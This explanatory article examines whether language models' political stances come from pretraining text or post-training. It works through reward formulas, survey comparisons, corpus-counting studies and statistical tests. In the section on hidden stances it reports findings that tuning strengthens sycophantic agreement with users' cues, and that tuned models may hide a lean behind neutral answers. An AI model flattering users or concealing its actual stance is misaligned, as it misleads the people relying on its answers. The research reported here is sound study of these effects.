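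A better method is to place the question in text that a base model would naturally continue. For *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) wrote the opening of an interview and had the model give the participant's reply in its own words. Another model then matched each reply to one of four survey answers. *Emulate or Estimate?* compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 economics questions from a Pew Research Center survey.

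All three base models came closer to the public's spread of answers than their post-trained versions did. For the larger Olmo 3 model, the average distance from the public's answers was 0.443 before post-training and 0.643 after it. The post-trained models' replies were also 8 to 14 times as similar to one another, judged by the word pairs they shared. However, the base models continued an interview, while the post-trained models were instructed to play a survey participant, so some of the difference may come from the instruction.

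### How a reward can swamp the base model's odds

Suppose the base model does give usable answers, and it supports road charges 60% of the time. How much of that will still show in the assistant? Shapira and colleagues' formula for preference optimization, which explained how agreement with users grows, applies to agreement with a claim as well. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, write it as

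π_tuned(*y*|*x*) = π_base(*y*|*x*) · exp(*β* · *r*(*x*, *y*)) / *Z*(*x*).

Here *y* is a response to prompt *x*, and *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The reward is *r*, and *β* measures how strongly training favours high reward. The tuned probability is therefore proportional to the base probability times exp(*β* × reward).

If *β* is 1 and every answer that agrees with road charges gets a reward 4.2 higher than every answer that doesn't, training multiplies the odds of agreement by *e*^4.2, or about 66.7. A base model that agrees 60% of the time starts with odds of 1.5 to 1 and ends with odds of 100 to 1, or 99.0% agreement. One that agrees 40% of the time starts at 0.67 to 1 and ends at about 44 to 1, or 97.8%.

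| Reward advantage for agreeing | Base model at 40% ends at | Base model at 60% ends at | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60% | 20 |
| 1 | 64.4% | 80.3% | 15.9 |
| 2 | 83.1% | 91.7% | 8.6 |
| 4.2 | 97.8% | 99.0% | 1.2 |

With an advantage of 4.2, the assistant's answers hardly show which side the base model favoured. Telling 97.8% from 99.0% with reasonable confidence would take around 850 answers from each assistant. Even a precise measurement wouldn't show which side the base model favoured, because the 40% model also reaches 99.0% if the advantage is 5.0.

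The formula is simpler in log-odds. The assistant's log-odds of agreeing equal the base model's log-odds plus *β* times the reward advantage. Someone who has both checkpoints can subtract the base model's log-odds from the assistant's to find how much post-training changed them, but the assistant alone isn't enough to separate the two terms.

Real training only approximates this formula. Rewards vary from one response to the next, and developers usually stop before the model reaches the optimum. The "base" in the formula is the model that preference optimization starts from. That model has normally been through supervised fine-tuning, which may already have replaced the odds from pretraining.

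### Measuring models against the public

The best-known early comparison measured models against survey respondents. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built a test called OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in Pew polls. They gave it to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, recorded the probability of each answer letter, and compared the results with the answers of the US public and of 60 demographic groups. Their alignment score for two sets of answers, *D*₁ and *D*₂, over a set of questions *Q* is

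*A*(*D*₁, *D*₂; *Q*) = (1/|*Q*|) Σ [1 − *WD*(*D*₁(*q*), *D*₂(*q*)) / (*N* − 1)],

where the sum runs over every question *q* in *Q*, and *N* is the number of answer options. *WD* is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move along the ordered options to turn one set of answers into the other.

Suppose a model always picks the first of four options, while a group splits 60:40 between the first and the second. Matching the two distributions means moving 40% of the probability by one place, so the distance is 0.4 and the score is 1 − 0.4/3, or 0.87. If the whole group picked the last option instead, the score would be zero. A fairly high score doesn't guarantee the same stance. If the model always picks the second option and the group always picks the third, the score is 0.67, even though they may be on opposite sides of the question.

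The base models best matched moderate or conservative people with lower incomes, while OpenAI's models tuned on human feedback best matched liberal, well-educated, wealthy people. AI21's tuned model stayed close to the base models, so tuning doesn't automatically cause this shift. One of OpenAI's later models, text-davinci-003, typically gave more than 99% of the probability to a single option, as the reward formula predicts when one answer has a large advantage.

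The evidence that the base models matched conservative views is weaker than the evidence that the post-trained models matched liberal ones. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues later argued that the base models may have matched conservative views because they split their answers almost evenly between the options.

OpinionQA compares models with the public, not with their training text. A base model that reproduced its training text perfectly could still score badly, because the people who write for the web differ from the people Pew interviews. If the pretraining text leaned liberal, post-training that moves a model towards liberal respondents may also move it closer to that text.

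The reward models that guide this training could be one source of the liberal shift, but the available evidence doesn't show it. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) applied the same score to seven open reward models and found that they best matched people from the American South with less formal education. Very liberal and very conservative people both ranked near the bottom. Scores spread thinly over all the options would produce the same pattern, so the objection to the base-model results may apply here too. OpenAI's own reward models were not among the seven.

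### Political leaning before and after

Perez and colleagues reported a political shift in 2022. According to Santurkar and colleagues, that study found that models tuned on human feedback often took left-leaning positions, for example on gun rights. Rozado's 24 chat models also scored left of centre on most of the 11 quizzes, while the five base models scored near the middle.

Random answers also fall in the middle, and the base models' scores were mostly indistinguishable from those of a simulated test-taker that answered at random. Rozado therefore called the result suggestive but inconclusive. The lean could still come from the pretraining text and become visible only after fine-tuning, even if neutral, teaches the model to answer coherently.

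Rozado also showed that a small amount of text can give a model a political lean after pretraining. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on about 32,000 passages from right-leaning magazines and books, together with machine-written answers, moved its quiz results to the right, and a similar left-leaning set moved them to the left. The right-leaning set contained 6.8 million tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of what Ettinger and colleagues used in the short stage after Olmo 3's main pretraining run.

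Later work used more prompts and let the models answer in their own words. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 89 statements from the Political Compass and the World Values Survey, an academic survey of social attitudes. They presented each statement in 30 different prompts and ran each prompt three times, which gave 88,110 responses. In all three open-weight families they tested (Falcon, Llama and Mistral), the instruction-tuned models leaned further left than the base models, whose overall scores were close to zero.

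Those near-zero averages came from scores that varied widely with the prompt. The base version of Llama 2 7B scored as moderately left-wing when the prompt asked for its opinion on a statement, and strongly right-wing when the prompt began "Please respond". A researcher who used only one of these openings would have reported a clear political lean, left or right depending on the opening. The instruction-tuned models mostly stayed on the left whatever the opening. On this evidence, post-training made the stance more stable and more left-wing, though it is hard to say what the stance was before.

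Rozado's later study, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025), uses methods that suit base models better, combining quizzes with three analyses of longer text. One counts phrases that Democrats or Republicans in Congress use disproportionately, another classifies policy recommendations as left, centre or right, and the third scores how warmly the models write about politicians. The base models again looked centrist on the quizzes, but they leaned mildly left in all three text analyses, less strongly than the chat models did.

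This is the best evidence among these studies that post-training amplified an existing lean instead of creating one. But part of the apparent increase may only reflect more coherent writing, because base models often write incoherently and the noise pulls any measured lean towards zero. The phrase count may also favour the left slightly, whatever the text. A model that Rozado trained to be right-wing used only slightly more Republican phrases than Democratic ones, perhaps because the Democratic phrases are more common in everyday English.

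If a model leans the same way before and after post-training, that doesn't identify the source of the lean. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo's pretraining and post-training texts take the same side in each policy area, so either could have produced its lean.

### When the stance changes

Comparing two checkpoints can show that something changed between them, but not when. For *Value Drifts*, Bhatia and colleagues saved their models every few hundred steps. At each checkpoint they asked the model 550 questions on 11 topics, sampled five responses to each, and had GPT-4o estimate the probability that a response was supportive, neutral or opposed. The "drift" for a stance is its average probability at the end of a training stage minus its average at the start.

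By this measure, fine-tuning Llama-3-3B on WildChat raised neutrality on immigration by 0.38, and neutrality was close to its peak after 9% of the run. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised neutrality by only 0.01, but it raised support by 0.15. Both runs began with the same base model, so its pretraining text can't explain the difference between them.

Bhatia and colleagues also conclude that standard preference optimization then causes "minimal to no value drift", but their figures are less clear-cut. The table gives the change in neutrality, support and opposition, in that order, after training on UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset. PPO, the classic reinforcement-learning method, penalizes the model for moving far from its starting point. SimPO, a simpler variant of DPO, drops the comparison with the starting model.

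| Method | Abortion | Immigration | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −0.05, 0.05, 0.01 | −0.10, 0.11, 0.00 | −0.18, 0.20, −0.01 |
| DPO | −0.13, 0.07, 0.06 | −0.12, 0.02, 0.10 | −0.10, 0.01, 0.10 |
| SimPO | −0.10, 0.11, 0.00 | −0.17, 0.18, −0.01 | −0.24, 0.27, −0.03 |

A shift of 0.27 is larger than the 0.15 shift that Alpaca produced, and the same study counts that smaller shift as evidence that fine-tuning sets a model's values. Neutrality also fell in all nine cases, so the changes are unlikely to be random. Most of the drop in neutrality went to support under PPO and SimPO, but under DPO opposition gained more than support on two of the three topics. The figures fit a weaker claim, that preference optimization seldom turned support into opposition or the reverse. A shift of 0.27 is still very important for explaining why an assistant says "I agree" instead of staying neutral.

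They attributed the small effects to paired responses that usually take the same stance. They also trained on 9,453 pairs whose responses took opposite sides, with the supportive response preferred. On these pairs, DPO raised support on immigration by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15, but PPO left it unchanged. Yet with the ordinary dataset, PPO had raised support by 0.11 and SimPO by 0.18. If the runs on both datasets started from the same fine-tuned model, the similar stances of paired responses can't fully explain the small effects.

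Preference optimization sometimes changes little. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) tested a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model for social stereotypes at different stages of training. The model scored 0.591 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.599 after DPO and 0.594 at the last checkpoint of reinforcement learning. However, the test measured stereotypes rather than policy stances, and a larger model may behave differently.

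A more controlled experiment varied the balance of opinion in the post-training text. Liu and colleagues took survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly answer differently. They built 11 training sets, with one group's answers making up from 0% to 100% of the examples in steps of 10 percentage points, and applied several combinations of training methods to three base models. On the questions covered in training, the models exaggerated the majority's share. This happened even with supervised fine-tuning, although its loss is in principle lowest when the model matches the proportions in the training set. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed much closer to those proportions.

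The training also shifted answers to questions it hadn't covered, in the same direction but by less. An assistant's support for road charges could therefore come from post-training text about other political subjects.

In a further test, the researchers started with 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B whose preference for Democratic answers ranged from 0% to 99%. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on an even mix of opinions brought every version close to neutral. DPO on an even mix left the versions near where they had started. These starting preferences came from fine-tuning, not pretraining. If the same holds for preferences learned in pretraining, an assistant's answers are better evidence of its earlier training when the last stage was DPO than when it was supervised fine-tuning.

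### Reward models that keep their base model's values

The example with a reward advantage of 4.2 used that advantage for both base models. Real rewards may depend on the base model, because developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. Christian and colleagues examined ten leading open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded each reward model's score for every token in its vocabulary.

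An earlier study by the same group had found that a Gemma-based reward model scored versions of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one scored "Freedom" highest, even though one developer had trained both on the same preference data. The larger comparison confirmed the pattern over 54 prompts, with Llama-based models ranking words about individual achievement higher and Gemma-based models ranking words about relationships higher. The pretrained Gemma and Llama models showed the same split in their probabilities before any post-training.

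The group then trained its own pairs of reward models, one on Llama and one on Gemma, with the same data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed for the first third of the run and then stopped narrowing. After comparing runs of different sizes, the researchers concluded that countering the difference takes roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more. Even that isn't always enough, since a reward model built on Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs, and two reward models from another team showed a large gap after more than 630,000. That team's method was designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities, and it may have preserved the model's values too.

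The reward models in these training runs started from instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma, so some of their values could have come from earlier post-training. The pretrained models show a matching split, which makes pretraining the more likely source. The experiments measured one-word answers about abstract values, so a preference for "Freedom" doesn't reveal a model's position on road charges.

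If policy stances pass into reward models in the same way, the base model affects the formula through both π_base and *r*. Suppose the reward model built on the 60% model gives agreement an advantage of 1, while the one built on the 40% model gives it a disadvantage of 1. The resulting assistants agree 80% and 20% of the time, so the gap grows from 20 points to 60. An inherited reward therefore exaggerates the difference between two base models, which a shared reward would hide. An outsider who sees only the assistant doesn't know which kind of reward its developer used. The developer may also have built the reward model from a different company's base model.

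### Creating, amplifying or hiding a stance

Post-training could create a stance the base model lacked, amplify one it had, or hide one behind neutral answers. Neutral answers have become easier to find. In November 2026, Osman and colleagues compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on politicians' posts, using five multiple-choice prompts per post. The table also shows how often the five prompts produced the same answer, with and without the "neutral" and "not sure" replies.

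| Model | Neutral answers | Agreement between prompts | Agreement without neutral and unsure replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1% → 22.1% | 60.8% → 49.5% | 67.8% → 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% → 11.4% | 56.9% → 61.7% | 70.1% → 73.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.1% → 16.2% | 56.5% → 54.2% | 63.0% → 70.3% |

Gemma's answers to differently worded prompts agreed less often after tuning, but hardly any of that drop came from switching between support and opposition. The tuned model more often took a side under one wording and stayed neutral or unsure under another. This is consistent with a partly hidden stance and with the neutrality rules that some companies publish for their models.

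The percentages don't show how the base models answered on the posts that later drew neutral answers. If a base model supported, say, 80% of those posts under every wording, tuning hid a real lean, but if its answers followed the order of the options, it had no stance on them. The low rates of neutral answers before tuning could also be an artefact, since a base model that favours one letter will rarely choose "neutral" unless that letter stands for it.

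Other evidence suggests that tuning changes what models say more than what they have learned. Grief-Albert and colleagues also asked models to estimate what percentage of the public would choose each answer. The tuned version of the larger Olmo 3 model made smaller errors than its base model (0.347 against 0.460), although its replies as a survey participant had been much less varied. This shows that the narrow range of replies was not due to ignorance, though knowing how opinion divides is different from having a concealed opinion.

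Research on social bias comes closer to showing that a model's direct answers can hide a bias. Weeber and colleagues had models rate fictional people, for instance as job applicants or tenants, and varied details such as gender and nationality. Instruction-tuned models tended to rate members of marginalized groups favourably, but negative biases persisted in tests where the subject was less obvious. A comparable test for road charges would have the assistant write news stories or advise a fictional mayor. If it declined to take a side when asked directly but favoured the charges in most of that writing, its neutral answers would be hiding a stance.

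Whether post-training created a stance or amplified an existing one is harder to determine, because the answer can depend on whether researchers examine the model's answers or its internal activity. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* reports that base models almost never changed their answers in response to misleading cues, which would suggest that tuning created the habit. But the base models' internal activity already contained a weak version of the pattern, and tuning made it three to five times as strong. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* likewise found that the components most responsible for carrying a user's opinion into the answer had an average effect of 0.051 in the base model and 0.116 after tuning. A political stance that appears only in the tuned model's answers could also have existed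 in a weaker form inside the base model.

Finding such a precursor provides little evidence about the majority view in the pretraining text. The reward formula can only multiply probabilities that are already above zero, so in that narrow sense preference optimization always amplifies something already present in the base model. With a reward advantage of 7, a base model that supports road charges 1% of the time becomes an assistant that supports them 92% of the time. The pretraining text had to make support possible, but it could still have been overwhelmingly opposed to road charges.

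Pairing each of several base models with each of several post-training recipes shows the influence of each more clearly than comparing one model before and after post-training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) did this for cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment. It swapped the instruction data of two base models, OLMo and T5, and found that bias patterns depended more on the base model than on the instruction data. In Bhatia and colleagues' work on immigration, by contrast, the choice of fine-tuning data determined whether one base model became neutral or supportive. Judgment errors and political stances may have different origins. OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as in training text, so the cognitive-bias result can't isolate the effect of the text.

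In an invented example, one base model ends at 85% support for road charges after recipe A and 45% after recipe B, while a second base model ends at 80% and 40%. Changing the recipe moves support by 40 points and changing the base model moves it by 5, so the recipe explains most of the variation. Pretraining text could still have a large influence, because the two base models may have learned from similar text. The experiment can measure that influence only if their pretraining texts differ in how much they favor road charges.

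## Counting the opinions in the training text

Swapping base models and post-training recipes can show how much pretraining text matters only if researchers know how the texts differ. The makers of a few open models, such as OLMo, Pythia and Falcon2, have published some or all of the training text. A researcher can count the documents that support a policy and those that oppose it, then check whether the model leans the same way.

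*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), an early example of this approach, looked for ethnic bias in C4, a cleaned collection of English web pages. A model given 294,000 generated questions showed a bias in favour of Jewish people and against Arabs. C4's text was also more positive about Jewish people than about Arabs, by 7.5 percentage points. The gap was 4.5 points in its *New York Times* articles and zero in its Al Jazeera articles, so a single figure for a whole corpus can hide large differences between sources.

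### From a corpus to a score

Classifying every document would take too long. Ceron and colleagues needed about 24 hours to classify 100,000 documents on one graphics processor. At that rate, the 9.7 billion web pages that Olmo 3's makers had left after removing duplicates would take 266 years. Ceron and colleagues instead drew random samples, usually of about 200,000 documents from each pretraining collection. To check that the samples were large enough, they sampled Dolma, OLMo's main pretraining collection, twice. In the first sample, of 100,000 documents, 4.1% were left-leaning and 1.5% were right-leaning. In the second, which was twice as large, the figures were 4.3% and 1.6%.

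The classification has two rounds. A language model first labels each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. A second prompt then goes through the left-leaning and right-leaning documents and records whether each one supports, opposes or takes no position on eight broad policies. If *S* documents support a policy and *O* oppose it, the corpus scores

(*S* − *O*)/(*S* + *O*),

which runs from −1 (all opposed) to 1 (all in favour). The score contains the same information as the corpus balance. If *b* is the share of side-taking documents in support, the score is 2*b* − 1, so a 60:40 split scores 0.2.

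The table converts some of the published counts into corpus balances. One column covers the Pile, Pythia's pretraining collection, and the other two cover text used for OLMo 2.

| Policy | The Pile | Dolma | OLMo 2 fine-tuning text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | 77% | 80% | 97% |
| Civil and minority rights | 75% | 79% | 97% |
| A larger welfare state | 68% | 77% | 92% |
| International cooperation and trade | 59% | 62% | 86% |
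| Limits on immigration | 46% | 41% | 16% |
| Law and order | 42% | 42% | 31% |
| Free markets and deregulation | 27% | 24% | 29% |
| Budget restraint | 27% | 22% | 23% |

The model's scores come from the reworded policy statements described earlier. Let *r* be its score on a statement, from −1 to 1, and let *a* be 1 if agreeing means supporting the policy and −1 if it means opposing it. The model's score on the policy is

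Σ |*r*| *a* *r* / Σ |*r*|,

where the sums run over all statements about that policy. The |*r*| gives firm answers more weight. Suppose a model scores 0.9 on one supportive statement and −0.1 on another. The plain average is 0.4, but the formula gives 0.8. Ceron and colleagues use the weights so that inconsistent answers count for less. The corpus score has no such weights, however, so a model could score higher than its training text even if its answers matched the text exactly.

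### Left and right in the samples

In the 2026 revision of the study, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, by between 1.66 and 6.28 to one. Political documents of either kind made up 5.4% of the pretraining samples on average and 2.46% of the post-training samples. An earlier version, which used a different classifier and OLMo 2 instead of Olmo 3, also found more left-leaning documents, but with ratios between 2.3 and 12 to one.

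The overall ratio is also a poor guide to particular issues, so finding the balance of opinion on road charges requires counting the texts about road charges. In the Dolma sample for OLMo 2, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 2.75 to one, but the cluster about gun control contained 234 documents from the right and 98 from the left. A cluster on British politics had 626 from the left and 155 from the right.

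Left-leaning and right-leaning documents also come from different kinds of website. Among the largest sources in Dolma, blogs supplied 17% of the right-leaning documents and 12% of the left-leaning ones. The gap was wider in Dolmino, a more heavily filtered collection used late in OLMo 2's pretraining, where the figures were 21% and 7%. Prominent news outlets supplied 14% of Dolmino's left-leaning documents but only 1% of its right-leaning ones. A quality filter that scores newspapers above blogs would therefore raise the share of left-leaning text. Dolmino had 3.1 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, a slightly higher ratio than Dolma's.

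### How accurate the labels are

All these numbers depend on how a language model labelled the documents. For the first round, the 2026 revision used Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Ceron and colleagues tested them on news articles. Two people with postgraduate degrees in relevant subjects had rated the articles from very left to very right, and a third person had settled disagreements. On its own, Qwen labelled 71% of the test articles correctly. It correctly labelled 73% of the right-leaning articles but only 51% of the left-leaning ones, and labelled most of the others neutral.

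Errors like these can hide a majority. Suppose 60 left-leaning texts support road charges and 40 right-leaning texts oppose them. A classifier that recognizes 51% of the first group and 73% of the second passes about 31 supporters and 29 opponents to the next round, so the corpus looks almost evenly split.

Labelling neutral text as political can cause the opposite error. The earlier version's classifier, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled 14.1% of neutral news articles as left-leaning and 5.5% as right-leaning. On neutral news alone, it would have found 2.6 left-leaning articles for every right-leaning one, which is higher than the lowest ratio in that version. But most neutral documents in a training corpus are unlike news. When Ceron and colleagues grouped 30,000 of them by topic, the largest groups were casual conversation, Python code and arithmetic, and only 658 documents fell under government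 and elections. The classifier must also have made this mistake much less often on ordinary web text, because it labelled just 4.2% of Dolma as left-leaning. The published figures for Qwen imply that it wrongly labelled about as many articles right-leaning (105) as left-leaning (93), so this explanation fits the newer results less well.

As a further check, Ceron and colleagues counted documents from news outlets whose articles people had rated as left-leaning or right-leaning. The list had 74 left-leaning outlets and 20 right-leaning ones, so the count would include more left-leaning text even if every outlet contributed equally. They also counted only documents that the classifier had already labeled left or right, so the check is not fully independent of the classifier.

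For the second round, people labelled 200 Dolma documents per policy. Ceron and colleagues describe the annotators' agreement as good for a subjective task. Qwen3.6 27B averaged 77% precision (the share of its labels that were right) and 88% recall (the share of true cases it found) across support, opposition and neutrality. GPT-5.4 mini had similar averages. Precision was lowest on law and order, at 69% for both models. Only 26 to 68 of the 200 documents on each policy took a side, so only a few dozen texts per policy can be used to test whether the classifier confuses support with opposition.

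### A correlation over eight policies

The correlation between corpus scores and model scores averaged 0.88, ranging from 0.66 for Pythia to 0.96 for Olmo 3 after supervised fine-tuning. The Pythia figure was not statistically significant. It may reflect the use of direct questions more than the training text, since base models answer such questions erratically and Pythia has no post-trained version to test.

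Each correlation is calculated from eight points, one per policy. With so few points, a correlation must exceed 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, and the standard 95% confidence interval around 0.88 runs from 0.46 to 0.98. The intervals for Pythia and the fine-tuned Olmo 3 overlap, so we can't conclude from these figures that one model follows its training text more closely than the other.

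Opinions on the eight policies are also far from independent, because people who support environmental regulation tend to support a larger welfare state too. A model that took the usual left-wing side on all eight would score 1 on the first four policies in the table and −1 on the rest. Its correlation with the Pile would be 0.90, even if its developers had written all its opinions by hand and it had never trained on the Pile. A correlation of about 0.9 therefore shows that the model and the corpus both lean left across the eight policies, but it provides little evidence that the model learned the finer differences between issues.

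It can't identify the corpus either. The four pretraining collections in the 2026 revision had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, and the Pile and RefinedWeb, Falcon2's collection, reached 0.997. If a model has correlation *a* with one corpus, and that corpus has correlation *c* with a second, then the model's correlation with the second must lie between

*ac* − √[(1 − *a*²)(1 − *c*²)] and *ac* + √[(1 − *a*²)(1 − *c*²)].

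With *a* = 0.88 and *c* = 0.96, the limits are 0.71 and 0.98. A model that matches one of these corpora well must therefore match the others fairly well, including those it was not trained on.

Pretraining and post-training text are nearly as hard to separate. The Dolma and fine-tuning counts in the table correlate at 0.93. In the study's first version, OLMo 2 after DPO correlated at 0.934 with its own preference data and at 0.955 with the fine-tuning text from the previous stage.

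Ceron and colleagues still think pretraining is the more likely origin, because the base models lean the same way as the finished ones. In the first version of the paper, they acknowledged that their method can't tell whether later training strengthens a stance or just makes the answers more consistent. They also note that a single left–right scale simplifies politics and that their samples are in English. Their results don't show how a corpus in another language, with different political divisions, would relate to the model trained on it.

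### Thirty-two court cases

Narrower questions give more data points. Xu and colleagues used 32 US Supreme Court cases, each about a specific dispute, such as whether states may ban religious gatherings during a pandemic. A random sample would contain very few documents about any one case, so the researchers searched the corpora by keyword. For *Baze v. Rees*, a case about execution by lethal injection, they searched for "lethal injection", "capital punishment" and the names of the two parties. They kept only documents under 4,000 words, which left 57 to 2,005 per case from Dolma.

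Llama 3 70B then rated each document from 1 (strongly against the court's decision) to 5 (strongly in favour), or marked it as unrelated. Xu and colleagues averaged the ratings and converted the average to a number between 0 and 1. Unlike the corpus balance, this number includes neutral documents. If 80 of 100 documents are neutral and the other 20 strongly support a decision, the corpus balance is 100%, but the average rating is 3.4, which a linear conversion would turn into 0.6.

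The search terms also affect the result. Including the parties' names removes irrelevant documents, but it favours texts that discuss the lawsuit over texts that only argue about the death penalty. When Xu and colleagues repeatedly dropped a random 20% of the documents, the averages barely changed. They therefore had enough documents, but this test can't detect what kinds of document the keywords missed.

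People checked a small sample of the ratings. Two annotators labeled the same 20 documents, and the rank correlation between their labels was 0.76. One of them labeled 60 documents in all, according to the appendix (the main text gives 80), and the rank correlation between those labels and Llama's ratings was 0.68.

The two OLMo models' answers correlated with the scores from Dolma, the corpus they were trained on. The correlation was 0.57 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.63 for the version trained further to follow instructions, and both correlations were highly significant. Even at 0.63, Dolma's scores account for only about 40% of the variation in the model's answers from case to case.

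### Comparing two correlations

Xu and colleagues also asked whether models resemble their training text more than they resemble people. Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.53 with RedPajama, a public approximation of the text its developer used, and 0.48 with the survey answers of Democrats. Chance could easily produce a gap of 0.05, so comparing the two numbers directly isn't enough. An ordinary test for the difference assumes the correlations are independent, but these both use the same model's answers to the same 32 cases.

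The Williams test handles this by taking into account how similar the two comparison groups are. Let *a* be the model's correlation with the first group, *b* its correlation with the second, *c* the correlation between the groups, and *n* the number of cases. In its standard form, the test computes

*t* = (*a* − *b*) √{ (*n* − 1)(1 + *c*) / [2*K*(*n* − 1)/(*n* − 3) + (*a* + *b*)²(1 − *c*)³/4] },

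with *K* = 1 − *a*² − *b*² − *c*² + 2*abc*, and compares the result with a *t* distribution with *n* − 3 degrees of freedom. For 32 cases, *t* has to be above about 2.05 or below −2.05.

Suppose that RedPajama and the Democrats correlate at 0.3, an invented figure. For Llama, *t* is then 0.28, far from significant. If they correlated at 0.9, *t* would rise to 0.71, because two similar groups share most of their random variation, so a small gap between them is stronger evidence of a real difference. Xu and colleagues found no significant difference for Llama, but GPT-4o and both OLMo models matched Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR significantly better than they matched the groups of people.

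Raw correlations can be misleading about which group a model resembles most. An older model called T0 correlated significantly only with the general public. The Williams test established that T0 was closer to the public than to the Supreme Court, but not that it was closer to the public than to Democrats or any of the corpora.

The same test can establish little with only eight policies. If a model had a correlation of 0.88 with one corpus and 0.80 with another, and the corpora correlated at 0.96 with each other, *t* would be 1.4, below the 2.57 needed for significance.

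### Why the studies disagree about post-training

Ceron and colleagues found some of their strongest correlations with post-training text. But Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between OLMo's answers and its post-training text, and suggest that post-training may have shifted the model's opinions only slightly.

Lack of data is a simpler explanation. Of the 32 cases, the search found relevant documents for only 15 in the fine-tuning data and 10 in the preference data. With 15 cases, a correlation must exceed 0.51 to be significant, and with 10 it must exceed 0.63, the highest correlation either OLMo model had with Dolma. A link as strong as the one with pretraining could therefore easily have gone undetected. Conversations written to train an assistant also rarely name the parties to a lawsuit, so the keywords suited this text badly.

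The breadth of the questions also affects the correlation. Ceron and colleagues combined hundreds or thousands of documents into most of their corpus scores, and many statements into each model score, so random errors largely cancelled out. Measurement errors pull a correlation towards zero. The standard correction assumes the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If the true correlation were 0.9, the reliability of the corpus scores 0.6 and that of the model's answers 0.8 (all invented figures), the observed correlation would be about 0.62. The true correlations behind the two studies' pretraining results may therefore be closer than the observed 0.88 and 0.63. But if much of the agreement over eight policies comes from a shared left-wing lean, 0.63 may be the better guide to how well a corpus predicts a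 stance on one specific dispute.

The studies also used different generations of OLMo with different post-training data. Running both methods on one model would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

### Fifteen topics in C4

*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) re-examined C4 on 15 political topics. It used equivalence tests, which check whether the evidence is strong enough to show that a topic's average lies within a narrow band around neutral. An ordinary test can't show this, because it may fail to find a bias simply because the sample is too small. The corpus leaned left and tended to favour the causes in question, especially gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion rights. Economic topics were closer to balanced, whereas in the Pile and Dolma, documents against free-market policies clearly outnumbered those in favour. The choice of topics may explain some of this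 difference, since raising taxes and expanding trade are narrower questions than free markets in general.

*Unveiling Political Bias in C4*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, gives figures for the comparison with models. C4 leaned left on 11 of 15 topics (73%) and was supportive on 12 (80%). Llama 3.2 3B's stances correlated with the corpus at 0.56, and Gemma 3 4B's at 0.40, which was not significant. Llama took the same side as the corpus on 87% of topics and Gemma on 80%.

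A model that supported every topic would also match the corpus 80% of the time, because the corpus was supportive on 80% of topics. Gemma's result is therefore no better than that of a model that always agrees. Any study that reports how often a model and its training text take the same side should include this baseline.

### When the classifier shares the leaning

A language model used to classify the training text may have the same political leaning as the model under study, which can create a false correlation between the text and the studied model's opinions. Suppose the texts on road charges and on airport expansion are both evenly split. Half the texts on each topic are clear, and the classifier labels them correctly. The rest are ambiguous, and it labels them all to match its own opinions, in favour of road charges and against airport expansion. The corpus then appears to be 75% in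 favour of road charges and 25% in favour of airport expansion. Any model with the classifier's opinions will seem to have learned them from this text.

Ceron and colleagues told their classifier to answer "neutral" when the opposite reading was equally plausible, which should reduce the problem. Their classifiers also came from different developers than the models they tested, but this helps less than it might because most assistants lean the same way. The human labels are the best protection, but only if researchers check the direction of the errors on each policy. A few dozen documents that take a side on each policy are too few to do that precisely.

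In the Supreme Court study, Llama 3 70B both rated the documents and was one of the eight models tested. There is no obvious sign that this inflated its result, since its correlation of 0.53 with RedPajama was lower than either OLMo model's correlation with Dolma. But RedPajama only approximates Llama's training text, so the correlation might have been even lower if a different model had rated the documents.

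The C4 study had its classifier read each document as four characters, a left-wing and a right-wing supporter of the policy and a left-wing and a right-wing opponent. OwnYourAI describes the results for an editorial on tax reform. Both opponents of tax increases gave it −0.8, meaning that it argued strongly against the increases. The left-wing supporter gave it 0, and the right-wing supporter gave it 0.5. Averaging the four scores reduces the influence of any one reading, and the differences between them show how much of a moderate text's "stance" can come from the reader. A researcher could also recalculate the corpus balance using only documents on which all four characters agree. If the correlation with the model then disappeared, ambiguous documents would have been responsible for it.

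### Equal order, unequal proportions

Even with better labels and more issues, a correlation between a model's stated agreement and the share of supporting texts would not show that the two are equal. In this invented example, only 60% of the texts that take a side on road charges support them, yet two models both reach 95% agreement, in different ways.

| Policy | Texts in support | Model A agrees | Model B agrees |
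|---|---|---|---|
| Road charges | 60% | 95% | 95% |
| Free buses | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Closing streets to cars | 40% | 85% | 5% |

Both models have a correlation of 1 with the text. Model A agrees with nearly everything and averages 40 points above the text. Model B turns modest majorities into near-certainty, an effect preference optimization can have, and differs from the text by 23 points on average.

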